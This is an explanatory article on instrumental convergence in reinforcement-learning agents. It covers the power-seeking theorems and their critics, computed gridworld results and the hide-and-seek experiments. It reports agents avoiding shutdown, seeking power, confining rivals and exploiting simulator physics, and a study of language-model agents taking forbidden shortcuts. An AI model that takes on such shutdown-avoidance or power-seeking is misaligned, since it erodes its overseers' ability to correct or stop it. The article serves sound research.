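# Emergent instrumental subgoals in game-playing and embodied reinforcement-learning agents

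## What would count as an instrumental subgoal in a trained agent

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. People fetch keys to open doors, and save money before deciding what to spend it on. Programs trained by reward, a method called reinforcement learning, sometimes do similar things. A program that gets points only for opening chests learns to pick up keys first, even though keys earn no points. AI safety researchers are interested in such cases because of an older prediction that capable machines with almost any aim would find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and gain control over their surroundings. Whether trained game-players are evidence for that prediction depends on exactly what they learned and how much of it their designers had already built into the game.

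### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and an environment changes in response. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network. At each step the environment also returns a number called the reward, which is often zero. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as a single game. "Embodied" agents control a body, which may be a real robot or a simulated figure that has to walk and push things.

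Training is trial and error. The network starts with more or less random actions, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts it to make actions that tended to precede high reward more likely. Nobody tells the agent which of its actions caused the reward.

What the algorithm tries to raise is the return, the total of rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

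G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and two steps further off it is worth 0.84. So a fifteen-step detour to fetch a key is well worth making if the chest stays shut without it. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and no unrewarded step could ever be worth taking. Even at 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away is worth about 0.00004. The designer who picks γ has therefore settled, before training starts, roughly how long a detour can pay.

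Designers also choose what to reward. An outcome reward comes only for the final result they want, such as a win at chess. A shaped reward also gives credit for intermediate steps, such as a few points for each captured piece. Shaping can greatly speed up learning, since a beginner that acts at random may almost never reach the outcome. However, the agent may learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. Shaping also makes instrumental subgoals harder to identify, because if captures earn points, capturing pieces is not evidence that the agent does so as a means to winning.

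The training algorithm uses reward, but the trained network need not pursue it. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) says in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that reward "chisels circuits into the AI". Two networks with the same reward history might score equally well in training but learn different things.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the prediction about survival and resources its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain subgoals because these would raise their chances of success across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose goal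 lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence.

Bostrom noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, that new technology can take more resources to develop than it returns, and that an agent that cannot easily turn raw materials into anything useful may not find it worthwhile to collect them. He thought rivals of similar strength complicate the matter, and did not claim to understand fully how. He was also writing mainly about superintelligent agents, which would recognise a useful means by reasoning about it. A small game-playing network may not reason at all, but training can still teach it the useful step, because the algorithm strengthens whatever tended to come before reward. There is no obvious reason why a step learned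 this way should carry over to other goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the instrumental convergence thesis into "Goal Realization", the claim that certain means would help agents achieve their goals, and "Goal Pursuit", the claim that agents will seek those means. He argues that Goal Realization does not establish Goal Pursuit. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things. This objection applies less to a game-playing agent, which is trained to maximize a single number and usually has no competing values. Simple games should therefore be the easiest place to find Goal Pursuit. Failing to find it there would be evidence against the thesis, unless the agents were too weak, but finding it would be little evidence about systems with many competing values.

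*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models, treats instrumental convergence as holding only under certain conditions. It cites the argument that agents with different goals may just as naturally choose different means. Experiments would have to show which happens in a given environment.

### Behaviour, subgoal, drive and proxy

Discussions of these experiments often conflate four things that require different evidence. In a hypothetical maze, a floor switch opens the door to the exit, and the agent earns a reward only for reaching the exit.

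Instrumental behaviour is an action, such as stepping on a switch, that earns no reward itself but increases the agent's later reward. Almost any agent that has learned a task of more than one step does this.

An instrumental subgoal is an unrewarded state that an agent pursues because it helps the agent obtain reward. The agent takes different routes to it as needed and stops pursuing it when it no longer helps. For example, an agent whose subgoal is to reach a switch that opens a door would find another way to the switch if a wall blocked its usual route, and would walk past the switch if the door were already open.

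An instrumental drive is a tendency to seek general-purpose means, such as survival, resources or control, across many final goals and in new situations. A game-playing agent with such a drive would gather fuel, keys and territory in games it had never played, regardless of how each game is won.

A proxy goal is something that was correlated with reward during training and that the agent pursues even when doing so no longer leads to reward. For example, an agent whose proxy goal is to reach the switch that opens a door would head for the switch even when the door is already open.

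The word "drive" comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who used it to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with most of what people want. His objection also applies to game-playing agents, whose behaviour on video can look much more like craving or fear than the experiment justifies.

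A subgoal and a proxy goal may produce exactly the same behaviour in the training levels. The switch always helps there, so an agent that goes to it because it helps gets the same score as an agent that simply goes to switches. The two agents behave differently only when someone changes the maze.

### Five tests

The first thing to check is whether the reward function really leaves the step unrewarded. In a standard teaching example, a robot earns a point for each empty drink can it collects and can return to base to recharge when its battery runs low. Recharging earns no points, but the usual version of the example deducts three points whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. The robot's apparent self-preservation comes entirely from this penalty. Without it, the robot would do at least as well to keep searching until its battery ran flat, because its rescuers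 would recharge it.

Another test is to make the step useless, change nothing else, and see whether the agent stops taking it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did this with seven computing tasks for language-model agents. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as submitting a job under someone else's higher-priority account. The rules permit the shortcut in two matched versions, but it helps in only one of them. An agent that takes the shortcut equally often in both is unlikely to be taking it because it helps. When the shortcut was forbidden but the official procedure could not succeed, agents took the shortcut 15.7 percentage points more often than at baseline. The overall rate was 5.1% across 1,680 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not infer a motive from these results, and say that their label names a type of action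 without specifying its cause.

In games, the agent has to be able to observe that the step has become useless, since otherwise its persistence shows only that it didn't know. Taking the useless step should also leave the agent worse off, because an agent that loses nothing by touching the switch on its way past has no reason to avoid it.

Another test is whether the same step appears under different final goals. The experimenter keeps the world fixed, changes the reward and trains a new agent for each goal. This takes a lot of computation, but it is the test that bears most directly on convergence. The choice of goals matters a lot. If all ten goals lie behind the same door, all ten agents will learn to open it because of how that world is laid out.

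One test of an instrumental subgoal is whether the step appears in new situations. Many game environments are procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds a random new level for each episode, and Murphy notes that agents must then generalise across levels instead of fitting themselves to one. But new levels from the same generator are a mild test. A stronger one changes something that stayed constant throughout training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in the changed setting. It may become incompetent, which is little evidence about its goals, or it may competently pursue something other than what its designers intended, which is goal misgeneralization. Only competent behaviour there helps to tell a subgoal from a proxy.

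The remaining test is whether the network represents the subgoal inside itself. From the outside, a learned reflex of the form "when a switch is in view, approach it" can pass for a plan. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. In some agents the parts that do this are separate and easy to point to. PlaNet, a system from 2018, has one learned model that predicts what will happen after a sequence of actions and another that predicts the reward, and it compares many sequences before it acts. Many game-playing agents consist of a single network with no such separate parts, and how far they plan internally is an open question. There have been attempts at an exact criterion as well: *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by *The Reasons that Agents Act*

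's own subtitle a study of intention and instrumental goals, sets out a formal one.

An unrewarded step alone shows only instrumental behaviour. There is good evidence for a subgoal if the agent also reaches the state by new routes and stops pursuing it when it no longer helps. A proxy goal is more likely if the agent keeps pursuing the state even when this lowers its reward. Showing a drive requires positive results from both the tests with other goals and the tests in new situations, and the agent must be pursuing a general-purpose means, unlike a floor switch.

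### What the designer supplies

A designer can supply much of the behaviour without rewarding it directly. The most obvious way is through affordances, the things an environment lets an agent do. In a well-known hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to lock boxes away from their opponents, which they could do because the designers had given them a lock action. Rewards can also encourage behaviour they don't directly target, as in the flat battery example. The discount factor and episode length also shape behaviour, because they determine how far ahead a means to a goal can be useful.

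Opponents matter because guarding and blocking have little use without a rival. Many game agents train by self-play, against copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. The effect of the mix of training levels is harder to spot. Agents that kept collecting keys they could not use had trained in levels with more chests than keys, where picking up every key was always sensible.

Every environment has affordances, and behaviour that depends on them is still learned, but this dependence limits how far a result generalises. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) separates tendencies that follow from the end designers impose, given a particular environment, from those that arise when features of training and circumstance happen to coincide. Opening the only door to the exit is necessary for reaching it and so belongs to the first kind, while collecting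 surplus keys looks much more like an accident of the training levels.

### A bounty and a chess engine

People write up cases that surprise them. They rarely make a video of an agent that fetches a key, opens a chest and moves on, or of one that might have hoarded keys but did not. The published cases are therefore no guide to how often such behaviour occurs.

A member of the online forum LessWrong offered $100 for an example of instrumental convergence that was surprising, natural and reproducible, where "natural" meant that nobody had built it to demonstrate the point. He ruled out conquest in the strategy game Civilization IV because taking over the world is the intended way to win. Another member objected to requiring surprise, arguing that a theory should first hold in ordinary cases, such as agents that gather resources in strategy games. The objection seems right if the aim is to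 test the thesis, but the bounty's author wanted a narrower kind of example, in which an agent made an unwanted grab for power even though a modest solution existed.

The winning entry was a version of Stockfish, a strong chess program, that its author had modified about eight years earlier. He had added a bonus for each step the program's king took up the board, hoping to generate fake games that would promote a joke opening in which the king comes out early. The program advanced its king at once when it searched only a few moves ahead, but when it searched further, it mostly attacked the other side first and advanced the king late in the game, when that was safer. This annoyed the author, who had not been trying to show anything about instrumental goals.

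In the altered Stockfish, attacking is a means that becomes worthwhile only with a longer view, but no learning is involved. Stockfish searches through sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best guaranteed score. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, its older, hand-written scoring function included terms for material, mobility and king safety. Playing games did not change that function, so no history of reward could have instilled a habit of attacking. The altered program shows that attack helps a king to advance and that a planner can find this out, which is Thorstad's Goal Realization plus a machine built to act on it. It does not show whether trial and error would leave a network with the same subgoal.

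The result is also confounded because the score was meant to reward only the king's advance, but checkmate still counted as infinitely good or bad. A deeper search finds more checkmates, so the program may have attacked because it had found a path to mate, which was worth more than any number of king moves. It may have kept its king at home because early marches ended in being mated. If so, winning and surviving were final goals that the programmer had left in the code.

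Another member suggested repeating the experiment without the score for checkmate. If the program still protected its king, it would be doing so because a checkmated king can't advance any further. The program would also no longer favor delivering mate early, since that ends the game before its king has reached the last row. The author agreed that this was the right next step, but said it would take more work because Stockfish handles checkmate in a different part of its code.

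## What theorems and computed gridworlds predict

Attacking helped the altered Stockfish with its one goal, but instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, so testing it requires a way to count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one and proves that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes staying switched on. These results are about optimal policies, which earn the largest possible return for a given reward function. A trained network may fall well short of that.

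### Two doors and four rooms

Suppose an agent stands in a lobby with two doors that lock behind it. The left door opens on a passage with one room at the end, and the right door on a passage with three. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there forever and collects that room's reward at every step. The agent is patient (its discount factor γ is close to 1), so rewards along the way hardly matter. The best policy is to go to the room with the highest reward.

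An observer who knows the map but not the rewards might assume that each room's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. With one room behind each door, the probability would be 1/2. Once the observer learns the actual rewards, the probability becomes 1 if the best room is on the right and 0 if it is on the left.

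The prediction depends on both the map and how goals are distributed. The figure of 3/4 assumes that goals are spread evenly over all four rooms, three of which are on the right. If only one room contains a reward, and the designers put it in the left-hand room nine times out of ten, the agent in the same building goes right only one time in ten.

### The POWER formula

To measure how useful a position is when the goal is unknown, Turner and colleagues define a quantity they call POWER:

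POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount factor, and R is a reward function, which in this setting assigns a number to every state. V*(s, γ) is the return that the best policy for R would earn starting from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution D, which the researcher has to choose. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With this scaling, an agent that can collect a reward of 1 at every future step under every reward function has a POWER of 1.

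If room rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the left-hand passage has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of its only room. From the right-hand passage, the agent can choose the best of three rooms. The largest of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1), so this passage has a POWER of 3/4. The probability of going right is also 3/4, but the two values match only because the rewards are uniform. If most rewards were close to 0 and a few close to 1, the agent would still go right three times out of four, but both passages would have less POWER.

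The choice of D can reverse the ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that if D contains only a reward function that gives reward for being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER on the map.

An older measure, empowerment, doesn't depend on goals. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, whereas POWER uses the agent's discount factor.

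Optimal policies don't always seek POWER. In a small map in the paper's appendix, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first move is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The agent can end up in all the same places and more by taking the first move, but it is a detour for most goals.

### What "most reward functions" means

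Because POWER depends so heavily on D, Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements of rewards to get a statement that holds for any D. For example, rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be placed in the four rooms in 24 ways. The largest reward is on the left in six of them and on the right in the other 18, and these counts are the same for any four different numbers. One option is better for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make that option better as make the other better.

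The proof relies on a symmetry between the options. If the left-hand room is relabelled as one of the right-hand rooms, everything the agent could do behind the left door becomes part of what it can do behind the right. For any reward function that makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of those two rooms makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour the left can never outnumber those that favour the right. The proof counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely they are, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be likelier than others to be specified in practice.

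The result holds at every discount factor only if the two sides match step for step, and few environments are that regular. The condition is easier to meet for an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward, because only the states where it can end up need to match. Many models represent shutdown as a single state with no way out. If the agent could settle in at least two other states, more rearrangements of the rewards favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown, so the agent tends to avoid it.

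One example is Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game stops on one final screen. If he goes another way, thousands of endings remain possible. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore make it optimal to dodge the ghost, including many that look nothing like the real score. The same reasoning applies to any single place where an agent could stay forever. A robot would tend not to stay permanently in the exact centre of a room, although it might pass through. It can't pass through shutdown, so it would tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

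### POWER on computed maps

On a small map, a computer can sample reward functions and estimate POWER directly. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, did this for a maze of 31 cells, drawing a separate reward between 0 and 1 for every state. They found the best policy for each set of rewards by value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate of each state's value and repeatedly corrects it from the estimates for neighbouring states until the numbers settle. This method uses the complete map and list of rewards. No agent explored the maze or learned from outcome reward, so the results describe what would be useful to an ideal agent.

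At a discount factor of 0.01, almost nothing counts beyond the next step. The agent can stay put or move, so it has a choice of two cells at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction. By the rule for the largest of k draws, its POWER should be about 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively, and in the computed maze POWER is highest at the junctions, as predicted. At a discount factor of 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the middle, where no part of the maze is far away.

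Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, H for a human and A for a powerful AI. They computed H's policies first, froze them, and computed A's best response to each, so A adapts to H but H never adapts to A. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent. Even so, the states where H had high POWER tended to be states where A had low POWER. In another version they forbade the agents to occupy the same cell. The correlations between the two agents' POWER were as follows, where 0 would mean no linear relation and −1 exact opposition:

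| Discount factor | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents less opposed and far-sighted agents more opposed. Short-sighted agents lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because they got in each other's way, so both were better off apart. With far-sighted agents, A had its highest POWER where it was close enough to trap H in a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor passed about 0.9.

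This conflict arises partly from how Harris and simonsdsuo assigned rewards. A state in the two-agent maze is a pair of positions, and every pair has its own reward, so H's reward in a given cell changes whenever A moves. Presumably A benefits from pinning H down because it then has more control over which pair occurs. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and neither could obstruct the other, they would have had nothing to compete over. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their conclusions as resting on anecdotal examples, but the corridor result shows that a motive to confine a rival can arise between agents with unrelated goals, given a corridor, a rule that makes blocking possible and enough weight on future reward.

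### From optimal policies to trained agents

An environment may contain options that a learner would never find. Turner and colleagues give an extreme example in which going left leads to two easily reached outcomes and going right leads to three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. POWER is higher on the right, but an agent learning by trial and error would in practice find two outcomes on the left and only one on the right. They therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policies the agent knows about.

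In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that policies be optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement turns every setting that leads to the first set into one that leads to the second. If n rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set. The two-door building has three such rearrangements, one for each right-hand room, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

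This condition is very broad. A procedure that ignores the rewards and picks one of the four rooms at random satisfies it, and goes right three times out of four. This procedure "tends to seek power" in the sense of the paper's title, although it doesn't evaluate power or anything else. The condition does exclude some procedures, such as one that always goes left.

The predictions also depend heavily on whether rewards are attached to actions or to the situations the agent ends up in. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five available actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose only climbing down let the player survive. If rewards were attached to actions, most ways of rearranging them would make one of the other four actions best, and the player would die, but if they were attached to the resulting situations, most rearrangements would make the player climb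 down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability through action rewards less worrying, and also less useful to designers.

Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. The player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the designers choose how much reward each gives. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, could not train a player to leave the first room, so changing these rewards would not make the player leave. An algorithm able to explore the next three rooms would train the player to stay for the key if keys gave more reward, and to leave for the sword if swords did. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that handles rare rewards much better, to be more retargetable still. They did not train agents to test this argument. An algorithm plausibly has to be able to reach an outcome before anyone can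 direct it there, but the player in this example leaves the room because the game's designers put the sword outside.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions were optimal in the states it visited during training. If a coin always lay at the end of the level, the set includes a reward for touching coins and a reward for reaching the end, so training leaves undetermined which goal the agent learned. They assume that the agent has learned some goal and that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from the set.

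The agent then arrives in a new state where one of its actions shuts it down. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training doesn't constrain their rewards, and swapping those rewards always yields another goal consistent with training. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it receives a repeatable state's reward each time it returns there. At a high enough discount factor, for every goal under which shutting down is better, swapping the shutdown reward with that of a repeatable state produces others under which carrying on is better. With n repeatable states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 3/4 for three states and 99% for 99.

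Some of this depends on the model's assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar's agent collects the off state's reward only once, whereas in the version by Turner and colleagues, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting it. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, but many games give a small penalty for every step. In those games, an agent with nothing left to gain would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

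Turner himself objected to the random draw. His example was a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. The set of reward functions compatible with that training includes one that rewards standing in the bottom left corner of any new maze, and countless others just as odd. In new mazes the mouse often headed for the top right and looked for cheese there, which hardly any of those functions would lead it to do. Features that had gone along with reward predicted its behaviour much better than a random draw from the set. Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and that the set does not generally predict how a network will behave in new situations. But she replied that one can still predict power-seeking, because power would probably be useful for whatever motivations the network picks up.

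That may be right, and Turner also expected agents with goals to show some instrumental convergence. But it restates Bostrom's informal argument. The fraction n/(n + 1) depended on the random draw, so without that draw the theorem no longer gives the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown.

### Dead ends and resources

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the underlying problem designer neutrality. Counting rearrangements leaves out the designers' influence on which rewards are chosen. In a later paper, he gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values favour one of the crimes, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but answer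 that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting rearrangements cannot settle how hard that is.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if the designers replaced the single off state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland if it is large enough. If that prediction is right, shutdown-avoidance is easy to prevent. If it's wrong because any sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of states isn't a good guide to behaviour.

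The two-door building has the same weakness. If lines painted on the floor of the left-hand room make it count as four places, each with its own independent reward, then four of the seven final places are on the left, and the probability of going right falls from 3/4 to 3/7. Hardly any goal that a designer would choose depends on which side of a painted line the agent stands. Treating rewards as independent draws therefore assumes that the agent's goals distinguish between all the states in the modeller's description.

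Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion about survival that depends less on how the states are divided. He compares what an agent can bring about from each of two positions. If one position offers everything the other does and something more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. "Randomly generated" means that no outcome is favored in advance, every pattern of preferences is possible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. A destroyed agent can do nothing further. With a little idealization, a surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing, and it usually has other choices as well. So survival is at least as good as destruction for any such agent, and often better. In games, this argument requires that survival take no effort and that ending the episode early earn no bonus. Otherwise, destruction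 offers something that survival does not.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad objects that the step from keeping options open to taking resources needs a separate argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

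Whether the theorem predicts that an agent will gather a resource depends on what the designer lets the resource do. Suppose the agent can pick up a coin in the lobby but never put it down, and the coin opens nothing. There are four possible endings with the coin and four without. If their rewards are independent and identically distributed, the agent takes the coin with probability 1/2, so it has no tendency either way. If the coin opens a fifth room, there are five endings with it and four without, and the probability rises to 5/9. Tarsney's argument has a similar limit. All-purpose resources such as money or energy would count as power if they made the agent better at achieving any end, but Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" because it requires a good deal of idealization.

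An early theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns resources directly. They modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that cares about some regions and can move resources between them. As Thorstad explains, they proved that the agent will strip a region it is indifferent to whenever this yields a net gain it can use elsewhere. It will also strip a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad finds this plausible and not very surprising, and notes that the result depends on how much weight each region gets. If the designers give a high weight to the region where people live, the same agent moves resources into it.

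Even with randomly generated goals, it is sometimes impossible to say which of two options confers more power without knowing what kind of goal the agent has. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options, shown here with four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which guarantees this instead of achieving it five times in six. An agent that only wants one particular outcome should take the second, which gives it that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time.

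Tarsney thinks power-seeking becomes easier to predict when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is useful for nearly every goal, unless the agent can already expect to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. He expects the theory to predict much less when there are many strong rivals and every gain in power closes off something else.

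## Hide-and-seek: tools, locks and trapped opponents

The best-known examples of trained agents taking unrewarded steps involve strong rivals, although Tarsney expected his theory to predict less in such cases. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among loose boxes and ramps. The agents received no reward for touching either. Over several hundred million games, they learned to build forts, climb into forts and lock away equipment that the other team could have used.

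### The rules

Each team has one to three agents, and an episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the room, and no agent gets a reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and each seeker gets the opposite. A hider's total can therefore range from −144 to +144, not counting a penalty of 10 for going outside an 18-metre square.

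The room contains three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, two movable ramps and a random layout of fixed walls. Agents are spheres that can move, turn, grab an object in front of them and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see anything within a 135-degree cone ahead of them unless something blocks the view, and they have 30 range sensors that detect nearby surfaces.

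The agents learned through self-play using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They all shared one network, but each acted only on what it could see and remember itself. A second network, the value function, estimated future reward during training using information about the whole room, including objects hidden from the agent. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away was worth 83% as much as an immediate one. At 0.95, it would have been worth only 0.7% as much, and the hiders would have had almost no reason to prepare.

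### Six stages

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to use the preparation phase to build a fort by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. The seekers could not move or unlock the boxes, so chasing no longer helped and they had to get over the barrier.

The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, run up it and jump in. After only about 10 million more, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase, lock them there and build their fort somewhere else.

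The seekers found a use for locked ramps, though Baker and colleagues had expected no further strategies. By about 380 million episodes, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box and "surfing" it across the room to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents apply force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so a seeker gripping the box beneath it could move itself and the box together. The hiders then learned to lock every box they weren't using before they started to build. Small teams often lacked the time to do this, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had found the defence. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider.

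This sequence is an example of an autocurriculum, in which competing learners keep creating new problems for each other. Seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a fort to climb into, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers climb them. Each team only had to improve against its current opponents, without foreseeing the sequence.

Ramp locking is the behavior most relevant to instrumental convergence. Hiders have no use for ramps themselves, so they benefit from moving and locking them only because this denies the seekers a resource. The two teams' rewards are exactly opposed, so anything that stops the seekers from seeing the hiders helps the hiders as much as it hurts the seekers. Turner and colleagues could not yet say when an agent that keeps its own options open will reduce those of others. In hide-and-seek, the scoring already gives hiders a reason to reduce the seekers'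 options.

Hiders also kept the ramp from seekers when they could not lock it. In a simpler "quadrant" version of the game, with one closed-off room and a ramp that cannot be locked, the hiders dragged the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a quadrant game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one lockable ramp, in which the hiders either moved the ramp inside or pushed it far from the wall and locked it. Hiders evidently learn to deny access to the ramp by whatever means the room allows. Comparing networks trained in different rooms does not show whether a single trained hider would switch methods if its usual one failed.

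### What the stages depended on

To test how much of this behavior the designers had supplied, Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less random variation between episodes, keeping the batch size (the amount of experience used for each update) the same.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
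| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Walls mattered most. With random walls, even games with one hider and one seeker went through all six stages, while no run without them got past ramp defence. A likely reason is that walls make the first fort easier to find by chance. In a corner, two boxes can be enough, but in an open room a lone hider has to close itself in on every side within 96 steps. It earns reward sooner by carrying a box around as a shield. If the hiders never build a fort, the seekers never need a ramp, and the later stages don't develop.

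Other choices affected how much experience the agents needed. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, could drastically increase the amount, as could changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, but the paper gives no figures for either. The standard run, with 64,000 short stretches of play in each batch, reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence within the episodes allotted. When the value function received only the agent's own observations, the agents got only as far as ramp use with the same amount of computing.

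These stalled runs are useful evidence on Thorstad's distinction between a means that would help and a means that an agent pursues. The rooms, objects and rewards were the same as in the successful runs. Once the seekers had learned to climb, locking up the ramps would have helped the hiders just as much, but the hiders did not learn to lock them.

OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies, including box surfing. The technology site Packt Hub lists others from the company's account. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it indefinitely.

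The designers added the 10-point penalty to keep the agents in a reasonable space, but that last exploit shows that it also closes off an alternative to building forts. A hider that can escape the play area has less need to deal with the seekers' tools, so the penalty encourages fort-building and locking without rewarding either. The surfing seekers relied on an accident of the simulator, which let agents push themselves without touching the ground. If they had needed to touch the ground, the last two stages would presumably not have occurred.

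### Food, and seekers in a corner

Baker and colleagues also changed the agents' reward. In one variant, they put five food pellets in a central square with sides a quarter as long as the room's. After the preparation phase, each pellet gave the hiders +1 per step if a hider was close to it and the whole team was out of sight. The hiders moved their fort to the food. The amount they ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders learned to build, levelled off once the seekers could use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps.

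The fort's location changed when a different location earned more reward, although only after the agents had trained with the new reward. This is fairly good evidence that the fort was a means of earning reward.

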